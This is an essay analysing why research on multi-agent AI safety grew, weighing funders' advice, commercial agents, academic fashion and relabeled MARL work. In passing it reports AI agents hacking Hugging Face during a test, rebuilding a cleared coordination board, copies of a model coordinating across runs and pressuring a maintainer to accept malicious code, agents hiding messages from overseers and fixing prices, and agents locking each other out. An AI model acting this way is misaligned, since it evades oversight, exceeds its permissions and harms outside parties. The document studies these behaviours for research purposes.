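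Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, offered more money but had no research area titled multi-agent safety. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* announced that it expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and its *TAIS RFP* describes the 21 research areas that qualified. The closest was on encoded reasoning and communication between models, which was one of seven favorites. Work on AI control could also involve several models. But in another favorite area, on preventing a model's worst behavior, applicants had to improve a single model and could not rely on other models to monitor it.

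Some of the most influential advice recommended other subjects, so advice in general can't have caused researchers to turn to multi-agent safety. Any credit belongs mainly to the Cooperative AI Foundation and its allies. They were competing with a funder that offered four times as much for other subjects as the joint call would offer for multi-agent safety a year later. If the field grew anyway, either the foundation's efforts were unusually effective or researchers had other reasons to take it up.

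### How advice could turn into papers

Funding is the most obvious way to guide research, and the Oxford grant is the best example. The foundation says the grant enabled Foerster's group to hire Schroeder de Witt, who later coauthored the 2025 report and a 2024 paper on how AI agents could collude through hidden messages. This connects a funder's decision fairly directly to a paper on multi-agent safety. Still, a researcher good enough to win that job could probably have found another one, and might have studied collusion there.

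Guidance can also give researchers a vocabulary. It is easier to write a paper about agents behaving strangely in groups if "miscoordination" and "emergent agency" already have definitions and a literature to cite. People around the foundation supplied some of these terms early. When the think tank researchers who counted zero papers in 2024 explained what multi-agent safety was, they cited a 2023 workshop talk by Hammond that had the same title as the later report. After several real incidents in 2026, Anderson argued on the foundation's blog that all of them had been anticipated, and quoted the report's warning about groups of agents with dangerous capabilities.

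The 2025 report had 111 citations by April 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, which labels seven of them "influential". That is a high count for a technical report just over a year old. But many authors cite a well-known survey after they have already chosen their subject, so the count is better evidence of how far the vocabulary spread than of why people did the research.

Bringing people together may be the foundation's cheapest method. In 2023 it ran a contest at the NeurIPS conference in which programs had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. A grant of $134,175 supported the contest, and 117 teams competed for $10,000 in prizes. The grant came to about $1,150 per team, far less than giving each team its own grant would have cost. A second contest, in 2024, drew 197 participants.

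*Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) gives some evidence that the foundation's events changed people's plans. Most participants in a 2024 retreat for senior researchers said it had started new collaborations and helped clarify their research priorities. Of those who attended that year's summer school, 74% said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. These are the foundation's own figures, and people who attend a summer school on cooperative AI are probably already interested in it. Tilli, who runs the foundation's grants, acknowledges that it was too early to judge the long-term effects.

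The fourth way is to make the subject respectable, which is the hardest to measure. A doctoral student who wants to study interacting agents has to convince a supervisor that the subject matters and could support a career. It helps if the student can cite a leading AI company that agrees. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) states, "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." According to the 2024 forecast, companies had little reputation to gain from the subject. Public endorsements change that a little for companies and probably more for academics, who depend on what their peers think is worth studying.

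A few people have said directly that guidance influenced them. Schmidt Sciences says that three papers inspired the joint call: the foundation's 2025 report, a Google DeepMind paper, and ARIA's account of why it started Scaling Trust. One advocate of large experiments with populations of AI agents thanked the foundation for providing an environment in which some of the ideas developed. Along with the retreat participants' statements, these are the most direct testimony available, but they come from a funder, an essayist and guests at an event, not from researchers explaining why they wrote a particular experimental paper. Researchers rarely explain that in print, because a paper is supposed to justify its subject by the importance of the problem.

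### Whether the sums were too small

One objection is that the Cooperative AI Foundation had too little money to cause the field's growth. It awarded £657,000 in new grants in 2024, or about $840,000. Open Philanthropy planned to spend nearly 50 times as much in five months. The foundation's support for students is smaller still. It chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applications in 2024. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, plus $600 for wellbeing and productivity. The fellowship doesn't cover tuition or living costs, so it can't support a full-time researcher on its own.

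But the field was also small. Arb Research estimated that 20 to 25 people worked full time in 2025 on its two agendas about interacting AI systems. Eight of the foundation's 12 listed grants ran into that year. If each recipient spent the money evenly over the years of the grant, those eight provided about $930,000 in 2025. At an assumed $150,000 per researcher, including overheads, that would pay for six people, or about a quarter of the field.

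A quarter is probably too high. Two of the biggest grants supported work on combining many people's preferences and on how people judge whether agents are helping each other, which aren't clearly multi-agent safety. Without those grants, the money would pay for about four people, some of whom may not be included in Arb Research's estimate. Even so, a funder that supports roughly a sixth of a field can plausibly affect how fast it grows, especially if it also runs the field's summer school.

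Some of the work in that sixth of the field would probably have happened without the foundation's support. Conitzer was an established professor of game theory who would surely have kept working on cooperation without the grant, although perhaps with fewer students. The fellowship figures suggest something similar, since the foundation turned down 134 of its 150 applicants, and most of them presumably already had a research idea in the area. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded some work that seems less likely to have happened otherwise. For example, it gave 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to measure AI systems' ability to coerce others.

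The objection will weaken. At the same assumed cost, the $10 million from the joint call would pay for about 33 researchers for two years, more than Arb Research estimated for the whole field in 2025.

### Whether safety researchers were listening

The other objection is that the safety community does not seem to have taken the advice. In August 2026, after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, one critic accused the community of a "monolith fixation". The critic argued that OpenAI had failed to monitor multi-agent risks even after seeing signs of them. Safety researchers, the critic said, then analyzed the attack mainly as a warning about a single model taking over. The critic also observed that multi-agent work rarely reaches the front page of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, the two main websites where safety researchers discuss ideas.

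The omissions by Anthropic and Open Philanthropy support this criticism. So does the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which includes multi-agent safety but does not rank it in the top three. If six years of advice had made the subject fully respectable among safety researchers, it should have ranked higher by then. Respectability therefore looks like the weakest of the four ways guidance can work, at least among these researchers.

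But people who don't post on LessWrong also write papers. All 12 grants on the foundation's 2024 list went to researchers at universities, and its contests took place at a machine learning conference. The foundation could have increased the number of papers by persuading academics while most of the safety community carried on as before. The critic also relies on the 2025 report as the standard statement of multi-agent risk, so the vocabulary had spread even where priorities hadn't changed.

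An increase in academic papers with little change in the safety community's priorities is therefore compatible with the guidance explanation. But we would equally expect this pattern if machine learning researchers had started studying agents because everyone around them was using agents, without having read the advice.

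## The view that commercial agents and academic fashion caused the growth

Researchers could have turned to interacting agents without any advice from funders. After 2024, companies sold capable agents to the public, and agents became one of the most popular subjects in machine learning. These two causes are separate, although they appeared at the same time.

### What became available

The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index lists 67 agent systems, about half of which went into use in the second half of that year. Staufer and colleagues applied stricter criteria for the 2025 edition, which lists 30 products, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, agents have also become much more capable since late 2024, especially at programming, where software can check results quickly and developers can use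 those checks in training.

Several of the new products made it easier to connect agents to tools or to each other.

| Date | Product | What it does | Whom the agents serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Agent frameworks, such as Microsoft's AutoGen | Let a programmer set up several language-model agents that message each other | Usually one developer |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic | Connects an agent to outside tools and data in a standard way | Usually one user |
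| April 2025 | Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from Google | Lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks | Possibly several organizations |
| June 2025 | Anthropic's account of its multi-agent research system | Describes a lead agent that splits a question among subagents, which search in parallel | One user |
| January 2026 | Moltbook | Gives agents a social network of their own | Thousands of people |

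The agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that acts on open-ended requests with little supervision. A company's risk and compliance staff usually have to approve a new agent, but a consumer can just install OpenClaw.

Release dates don't show how many people use these products. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey & Company survey from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. But experimenting takes little commitment, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Plushcap's *Multi-agent systems* counts mentions of multi-agent systems and related terms on company blogs, and found 658 in 2024, 3,205 in 2025 and 5,620 by late November 2026. Companies blog about what they hope to sell, so this is only a rough sign of commercial attention. The Department's report,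 which relies on interviews with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, gives a more cautious picture, in which agents were appearing in most industries in mid-2026 but companies were still working out what to use them for.

### How products become papers

The simplest way commercial models could have caused the growth is by giving researchers cheap access to capable agents. Before language-model agents, a researcher who wanted to watch a group of programs interact usually had to train them first. Commercial models can negotiate, follow written rules and use tools without further training. A researcher can now simulate a market or a shared fishery by writing some prompts and paying for the models' output.

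Products also give researchers new things to observe. The research initiative AI Digest runs a public experiment called the AI Village, in which agents share a goal and a group chat, and each has its own computer. The Village started with four agents. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following their daily runs as an outside observer.

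Anthropic reports that behavior it saw in real-world use of its product inspired one of its experiments, which gave agents orders to convert the same code into different programming languages. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model, with three agents per episode and a four-hour limit. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a resolution. Researchers might have thought of this test without seeing that behavior, but they would have had less reason to expect agents to fight over such an ordinary task.

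Security failures lead to papers on attacks, and then to papers on defenses. Eight of the 30 products in the 2025 index had known incidents or reported security concerns, many of which involved hidden instructions in web pages. The developers of 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results, which also leaves outsiders a lot to find out. But most of the security failures involve a single agent, so they explain the growth of agent security research better than the growth of multi-agent safety research.

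Companies pay for some of the research. Anthropic's test of conflicting orders took up to 1,440 agent-hours per model, and in another experiment up to 80 agents spent 12 hours trying to build a game together. Few university groups could easily afford experiments of that size. Companies can also support research through guidance, as when Google DeepMind helped launch the 2026 funding call. Both causes would have contributed to a paper from that call.

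Finally, agents can write papers. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, a monthly record. From October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written work. Machine-written papers raise the count for nearly every subject, so they belong in the baseline for measuring growth in multi-agent safety research.

### Two studies of Moltbook

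Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, but intended only for AI agents. They post in topic-based communities, reply to each other and vote. The site launched on January 27, 2026, and at least six papers about it had appeared by the end of February, including *MoltNet* (2026), *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026).

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) began the largest study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, that month. They used a program to repeatedly collect new posts and comments through Moltbook's public interface, and by October 6 they had about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. They then applied methods that other researchers had developed for studying human social media.

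In many ways the agents resembled people. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most got little attention, and new comments tailed off with a post's age much as they do on Twitter. Voting was different. If *n* is the number of comments on a post, average upvotes grew roughly as

$$\text{upvotes} \propto n^{0.79}$$

A post with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would get about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four possible explanations, including hidden downvotes and the poster's reputation, but don't know the cause.

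Only a small part of this is safety research. De Marzo and colleagues argue that the network's shape would let misinformation persist and reach every agent through a few highly connected ones, which attackers could exploit. They infer this from network theory and did not track any false claim as it spread.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied a question closer to safety, which was how often agents tell each other to do things and whether other agents object. They used a public archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They gave each post a risk score, calculated as the number of action words, such as "run", "must" and "how to", divided by the post's length. They counted the 7,173 posts (18.4%) with a score above zero as "action-inducing". They also used keywords to sort the comments into endorsements, warnings, insults and everything else.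 Warnings were more common under action-inducing posts than under others, and insults were rare under both.

The 18.4% figure is a weak measure of danger. A single "should" puts a post in the risky group, so harmless advice counts alongside instructions to run malicious code. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they could not tell whether any agent carried out an instruction. The data also contain only about one comment for every seven posts, so most of the posts have no recorded warning or other reply. The difference in warnings is more interesting, but when a post mentions commands, agents might only be repeating cautious phrases they learned in training.

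Both studies also depend on the users being independent agents. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the data that De Marzo and colleagues collected include posts or comments from only about 12% of that number. They cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an account was autonomous. Bots had also flooded some posts with spam, so that fewer than 1% of posts held about half of the stored comments. De Marzo and colleagues excluded those posts.

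Neither study could have existed without Moltbook, so they are the clearest examples of papers that a product caused. It is less clear whether Moltbook increased the total number of papers. De Marzo and Garcia had already published work in 2023 on the networks that language models form when they interact in simulations. Without Moltbook, they would probably have written another paper about groups of language models. Wang works in a biomedical engineering department, so Moltbook seems more likely to have brought Wang into the field.

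### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that groups of agents had acted against real outside targets during tests. In an OpenAI test of hacking ability, the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The agents had been coordinating through a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's systems. A security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI cleared the board in early July after the agents caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents rebuilt it within days by another method and coordinated more aggressively.

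In August, the UK AI Security Institute announced that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. The model had also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

Anderson argues that these failures are dangerous partly because they are correlated. When one copy of a model starts to misbehave, other copies in the same situation are likely to follow, and some of the OpenAI agents gave their peers' behavior as a reason to continue. A monitor built on the same model might make the same mistake, so Anderson recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from a different family. Groups can also do more than their members could alone. The OpenAI agents used methods that others had posted on the message board, and might have failed without them. Yet Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent tests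 in the documents that AI companies publish about new models.

The part of Anderson's account about subagents supports the product explanation especially well. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents under a lead agent helped make them defer to other agents. Companies want subagents because subagents let them split up large tasks for customers. If OpenAI is right, a feature built for commercial reasons helped create a safety problem that researchers now have to study.

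These incidents don't show how ordinary products behave, because OpenAI had turned off some monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incidents also came too late to explain most of the growth. Researchers had submitted their papers for the main 2026 conferences months before the public heard about them.

### Following the crowd

Suppose nobody had yet studied whether pricing agents collude. A researcher who responds to need might study it anyway, because collusion costs shoppers money. A researcher who follows fashion would wait until a few papers had attracted attention, because a popular subject offers more citations, workshops to submit to, reviewers who already think it matters, and employers who are hiring.

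Both researchers might eventually write the same paper, so it is rarely possible to tell their motives from a single paper. The difference is easier to see across a whole field. If fashion is the main motive, papers should cluster on popular topics while related problems that are equally serious get little attention.

There is good evidence that researchers in general follow crowds. Tian Wei and colleagues found in 2013 that papers in the American Physical Society's journals were more likely to be in fields that already had many papers. In AI, the number of papers on a subject often rises suddenly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2025. Papers with a language-model keyword numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

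A sudden rise doesn't prove that researchers were following fashion, since language models also became far more useful in those years. Khanbayov and Kurban's practical advice is more revealing. They suggest choosing topics that are less than three years old, grew at least 2.5-fold in the latest year, appear at several conferences and have clear founding papers. None of these criteria concerns the topic's importance. By these criteria, work on agents was one of the best choices in 2025, and anyone who followed the advice would have added to the growth that made the topic attractive.

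A topic's fast growth may not last. Khanbayov and Kurban applied similar criteria to data from 2022 and flagged 71 topics as likely to take off. Only 19 of them tripled or more over the next three years. Most of the other 52, such as federated learning (training one model on data that stays on many separate devices), had been growing fast and then leveled off.

Interest in agents also showed in the conference program. At least three of the 40 events on the workshop list in ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) had agents or agentic AI in their titles, including one on agents' safety and security. A workshop gives researchers a deadline, an audience and a place to publish early results, so it can lead them to write papers they had not planned.

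Research on Moltbook shows signs of both need and fashion. Researchers needed data on large groups of agents with different owners, and Moltbook supplied it. But the number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week around the launch and later fell by more than 90%. In May, after the initial rush had ended, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) still called the site "a primary point of reference" for understanding agent interactions. That might be true, since there were few alternatives, but we would also expect this description if researchers were studying Moltbook partly because so many others had.

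### Did multi-agent safety outgrow agent research?

Research on language-model agents grew much faster than safety research as a whole. Staufer and colleagues report that more than twice as many papers on Google Scholar mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in 2020 to 2024 combined. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 conference papers, finds growth in both agent and safety research.

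Three literature reviews give yearly counts for narrower subjects. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) covers agents that write software. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) covers assistants that serve one user but affect other people. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) counts papers that introduce tests for language models and finds that a rising share of these tests concern agents and tools.

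| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers at the five conferences | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.4-fold |
| Papers on tests for language models | 2,735 | 5,277 | 1.9-fold |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 370 | 744 | 2.0-fold |
| Papers with the keyword "agent" | 12 | 51 | 4.3-fold |
| Papers with the keyword "multi-agent system" | not given | not given | 4.7-fold |
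| Company blog mentions of multi-agent systems | 658 | 3,205 | 4.9-fold |
| Studies of assistants that affect other people | 3 | 15 | 5.0-fold |
| Papers and posts on agents that write software | 6 | 34 | 5.7-fold |

Several of these numbers are very small, and five of the six items on software agents in 2024 were blog posts. The keyword counts also depend on wording, since "LLM agents" rose 11-fold, much more than "agent" alone. Still, different people using different methods found that work on agents grew roughly fivefold while safety papers doubled.

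Multi-agent safety probably grew more slowly than that. To keep up with a fivefold rise, it would have needed to grow about 2.5 times as fast as safety research as a whole. The number of outputs in Arb Research's two annual reviews rose fourfold, from 6 to 24, but much of that increase came from a wider search. The conference counts are too small to show whether multi-agent safety kept up, because moving three papers from one year to the other could change the result. If 21 of the 45 multi-agent safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* date from 2024 and 2025, a split of 4 and 17 would roughly match the growth of "multi-agent system", while 7 and 14 would match the growth of safety research.

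The choice of comparison therefore matters a lot. Suppose that multi-agent safety papers tripled in 2025. The subject would have grown unusually fast compared with safety research, which might look like an effect of guidance, but more slowly than agent research. The spread of agents could then account for the whole increase, because even a shrinking share of a field that grows fivefold can yield three times as many papers.

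Guidance may still have had an effect. Most people who work on agents want them to perform better, and without funders' encouragement an even smaller share might have worked on safety. But growth above the safety baseline isn't enough to show that guidance worked.

### Most groups of agents have one owner

The main objection to the product explanation is that commercial agents would prompt a different kind of research. Companies mostly deploy agents that work alone or for a single principal. Conflict and collusion between agents with different owners are central to multi-agent safety, but such agents rarely meet in commercial use.

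The Department's interviews support this objection. Organizations had many agents but were not deliberately connecting them into larger systems. In coding tools, a lead agent might create several workers, all serving the same user. In customer service, one agent might pass a request to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the full context of the conversation. That leaves little room for miscommunication and even less for collusion such as price fixing.

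Product support for agent standards shows a similar pattern. Of the 30 products in the 2025 index, 20 supported MCP, which connects agents to tools, but only 6, all business platforms, supported A2A, which connects agents to each other. Supporting A2A doesn't show that anyone used it to connect agents from different companies, so fewer than six may have been used that way. Even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in promoting multi-agent systems, said in August 2026 that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy".

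Products therefore explain research on malicious web pages, teams of coding agents and agents that approve each other's mistakes. They are a much less convincing explanation for work on bargaining, threats or collusion between different owners' agents, because researchers had few such encounters to observe.

One reply is that researchers can use a product without copying the way customers use it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents acted as competing sellers with the same costs, each told to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The experiment didn't require a real market of this kind, only models that could play the game. Cheap access to models therefore helps explain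 how the experiment was possible, but it doesn't explain why the researchers chose to study collusion.

Agents with different owners are also starting to meet by accident. The Department notes that assistants working for different employees can run into each other in shared documents, calendars and code. Consumers' agents are beginning to use companies' customer services. The experiment with conflicting programming orders imitates one such case, in which colleagues have given their agents incompatible tasks. Moltbook, despite its spam, brought together agents belonging to thousands of people.

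Researchers may also be preparing for what they expect to happen. Anthropic describes an increase in real-world interactions between agents as imminent, and it makes sense to study how to detect a cartel of agents before the first one forms. But the product explanation then depends on forecasts about products, and the Cooperative AI Foundation was also publishing forecasts of this kind.

Academic fashion does little to explain why researchers chose multi-agent safety in particular. It can explain why a researcher chose agents over image recognition, but a researcher who only wanted a popular subject could have written about coding agents, with far more papers to cite and more employers interested in the results. Somebody who chose collusion instead probably had another reason, perhaps funders' advice or their own training. Economists and multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers had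 been studying bargaining and collusion long before anyone sold a language-model agent.

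## The view that much of the growth is relabeled multi-agent reinforcement learning

According to the relabeling explanation, some of the papers now counted as multi-agent safety continue older research in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) with a new introduction. MARL researchers had trained programs to share resources, follow conventions and punish freeloaders for years before 2024.

A multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) paper can inflate a count of safety papers only if someone describes it as safety research. If a MARL researcher starts testing language models for collusion out of concern about the risks, that isn't relabeling, even if the methods are old, because the research wouldn't have happened without that concern.

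Relabeling can add papers to a count of multi-agent safety research, but it exaggerates the growth rate only if the relabeled share rises. Suppose the count grows from 20 papers in one year to 50 in the next. If 40% are relabeled in both years, 12 of the 30 additional papers are relabeled, but the genuine ones still grow 2.5-fold, from 12 to 30, the same rate as the total. If the number of relabeled papers instead rises from 2 to 20, or from 10% to 40% of the total, the genuine ones grow only 1.7-fold, from 18 to 30.

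The best argument for this explanation is that multi-agent safety is such a small field. If its share of safety papers had stayed the same, the three main machine learning conferences would have accepted about 14 papers on it in 2025. Suppose they also accepted 200 MARL papers that year, an invented number. If one in twenty of those had gained a few sentences about risk and been counted as multi-agent safety, that would have added 10 papers.

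MARL researchers also helped create the new name. Joel Leibo of DeepMind co-wrote the 2020 agenda that launched cooperative AI with seven others, and he helped lead Melting Pot, a suite of games that tests how learning programs treat each other. Researchers like Leibo already had plenty of work that fitted the agenda.

### An unclear boundary

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the 2024 survey that found no multi-agent safety papers at three leading companies, shows how hard it is to decide which papers count as multi-agent safety research. A footnote to its summary distinguishes work specifically on multi-agent safety from papers on "multi-agent interactions in general", such as *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the expanded version of the suite.

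But *Melting Pot 2.0* was among the papers their search missed, and elsewhere they call it relevant work. They seem to have thought it was close to the boundary without ever having to decide which side it was on.

### Four tests for relabeling

There is no standard way to detect relabeling, but four questions each get at part of it:

- The harm test: does the paper name a specific harm that interacting agents could cause?
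- The measurement test: does the experiment measure that harm, or something close to it?
- The design test: would the study have looked different if the researchers had had no interest in safety?
- The track record test: does the paper differ from its authors' earlier work?

The design test is the closest to the definition of relabeling because it depends on what would have happened without the safety aim. That is always partly a guess, so this test is also the hardest to apply.

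### When the experiment measures performance

*Melting Pot 2.0* is a good example of the older research. It has more than 50 small game worlds and 250 test scenarios. Researchers can train their programs in a world for as long as they like, but the test adds players that the programs did not encounter in training. In one scenario, four programs that prefer red berries join twelve players that plant green ones, and have to go along with the majority.

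The main score is the average reward of the programs being tested. It leaves out the other players' rewards, so a program that gains by making them worse off can score well. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring how the other players fare, but only as a secondary measure. They treat it as a sign of how the programs might affect people and connect it to AI safety.

The suite's stated purposes are to get AI capabilities researchers to consider social consequences earlier and to help build AI with humanlike social skills. A suite meant only to develop social skills would probably have looked much the same. The actual suite also extends *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which had about 85 scenarios, so it shows little change on the track record test.

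*Melting Pot 2.0* does badly on these tests, but it isn't relabeled work. It came out well before the growth and presents its work mainly as a tool for multi-agent research. It would contribute to relabeling only if someone later counted it, or very similar work, as new safety research.

A paper can use Melting Pot without being safety research. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports results on four Melting Pot games, but it leaves out the test scenarios with unfamiliar players and replaces the players' separate rewards with a single shared one. The players therefore no longer have conflicting interests, and the experiment only measures how well they perform as a team.

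The name of a method can be even more misleading. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, describe a way to train a language model on judgments about which of several answers is best. Standard methods assume that preferences are consistent, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Groups of people often break this rule. Other researchers had therefore turned training into a game between two players, each trying to produce the answer that a judge prefers. Wu and colleagues extend the game to many players, each of which tries to maximize

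$$J_i = P(\text{answer } i \text{ beats the others}) - \tau D_i$$

Here *D* measures how far the player has moved from a trusted reference model, and τ sets the penalty for moving. The formula has no term for harm that the players might do to each other or to anyone else. The opponents are mostly past versions of the same model, or versions trained to score well with different judges. After training, the model answers questions on its own.

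Wu and colleagues tested the method on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, it scored 52.3, compared with 48.0 for the best rival training method. They did not measure any harm from interacting agents, and researchers with no interest in multi-agent safety could have run the same study.

Arb Research nevertheless listed the paper in its 2025 review as one of 12 outputs under "Tools for aligning multiple AIs". Wu and colleagues do describe their subject as alignment, and they mention "multi-agent alignment scenarios" in passing. But it was the reviewers who chose to group the paper with work on interacting AI systems, and they warn that they spent only about two hours on each entry.

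### When the experiment is about harm

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that hide messages to each other in harmless-looking text. Its argument for why agents might do this doesn't assume any wish to deceive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trading agents earn 6 points each by competing honestly and 10 by colluding, and that an overseer fines each of them 8 points if it catches them colluding. Open collusion then earns 2 points and hidden collusion still earns 10, so training that rewards points would favor hidden collusion.

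Motwani and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In group tests, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an overseer about 26% of the time. In a separate case study, GPT-4 refused to give a user inside information about a company until it had a way to do so that the overseer seemed unlikely to notice. The researchers concluded that monitoring would probably contain the models of the time, but that the ability to collude was improving quickly.

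This paper easily passes the harm test. It mostly passes the measurement test, although its experiments measure whether agents can hide a message, not how much damage they would do with it. It also passes the design test, because it examines when agents have an incentive to collude and whether an overseer could stop them. A study of hidden messages for their own sake would still need someone to hide them from, but it would have less reason to cover those questions.

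The collusion paper builds directly on earlier work by its last-named author, Christian Schroeder de Witt, on hiding information in the output of AI models so that no statistical test can reveal it. But that earlier work comes from information security rather than MARL, and the question about colluding agents was new.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, also start from named harms. They used GPT-5.1 to screen 1,612 entries in a catalog of AI risks, and it classified 604 (37.5%) as involving strategic interaction between several parties. The model then matched each of these risks to one or more of six simple games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. GPT-5.1 turned the matches into 1,816 written scenarios with numerical payoffs, and 1,535 passed a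 check for realism and correct structure.

In one scenario, a defense minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. Across 15 language models, 39% of choices failed to maximize the two sides' total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

The harms are specific but measured indirectly, since each model makes a single choice in a written story, without using tools or talking to the other side. In the weapons scenario, the model is advising a human minister, so the danger may not come from interaction between AI agents. The 39% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents would cause such harm in practice.

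The design test is harder to judge. Cobben and colleagues compare their benchmark with several earlier ones that put language models through abstract games, including one with 720 games. Without the safety aim, they could have kept the same six games and scoring and dropped only the stories. That would have changed what the benchmark measured, because according to EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a page on this line of research, describing a situation explicitly in terms of game theory made the models choose more selfishly.

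Zhijing Jin, one of the senior authors, had already done similar work on GovSim, the 2024 benchmark about sharing a stock of fish, and on later studies of how language models behave when they can free-ride on others and when moral principles conflict with payoffs.

### Where the tests disagree

| Paper | Specific harm | Experiment measures it | Design depends on safety | Differs from earlier work |
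|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Melting Pot 2.0* | Partly | Only as a secondary measure | No | No |
| *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* | No | No | No | Unclear |
| *GT-HarmBench* | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

*GT-HarmBench* gets the same result as *Melting Pot 2.0* on track record, but this is misleading because Jin's earlier papers were already about cooperation failures among language models, and continuing with the subject isn't relabeling. The test will wrongly count a group that has worked on multi-agent safety for five years as relabeling its work, but not a newcomer following a fashion. A continuous track record is evidence of relabeling only if the earlier papers had no safety aim.

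The harm test has the opposite problem of being too easy to pass. A MARL researcher can name collusion or an arms race in a paper's first paragraph and then run the experiment they had already planned. Such a paper would fail the measurement test, but so would sincere safety research on harms that are hard to measure. Researchers can't start a real arms race, for example, so they have to rely on indirect measures.

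The design test is therefore the one to use, with the others as evidence for it. By that test, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* is clearly new safety work and *GT-HarmBench* probably is. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* isn't multi-agent safety work, but others misclassified it as such. None of the four papers is a clear case of MARL researchers presenting old work as safety research, though four hand-picked papers can't show how common such cases are.

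### What the 2026 funding call ruled out

The funders of the June 2026 joint call seem to have expected some relabeling. Schmidt Sciences lists classical game theory settings, such as repeated simple games and basic auctions, as out of scope unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. Such agents communicate in ordinary language, use tools and remember earlier events. Much of the older MARL and game theory research would not meet this requirement as it stands.

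The funders also excluded work that mainly makes agents more capable, including better at cooperating, unless it had a clear safety motivation. Work was out of scope "regardless of framing" if its main result was a system that performs better and the safety analysis was secondary or added afterward. This rule is very close to the design test, and it suggests that the funders expected proposals for capability research with a safety introduction and wanted to discourage them.

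A team can't simply apply an existing reputation system or identity scheme to AI agents. It has to account for the ways agents differ from people, such as their ability to copy themselves.

None of this measures how much relabeling occurred. Funders can exclude a kind of work as a precaution, before receiving any applications for it. The list also excludes work for other reasons, such as already having support elsewhere or concerning only individual agents. The funders have not published how many applications they rejected on these grounds, and the number would be hard to interpret because the exclusions would have deterred some of the people most likely to relabel their work.

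The call's exclusions also don't depend on whether work has been relabeled. A researcher might invent a simple game to study a new danger from AI agents, without drawing on an earlier project. That would be new safety research, but the call would exclude it if the researcher had no plan for moving beyond the game. The call might exclude *GT-HarmBench* for the same reason, since its models make one-off choices in two-player games. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* is much less likely to be excluded, because Schmidt Sciences cites it as an example of a danger that it wants researchers to test for.

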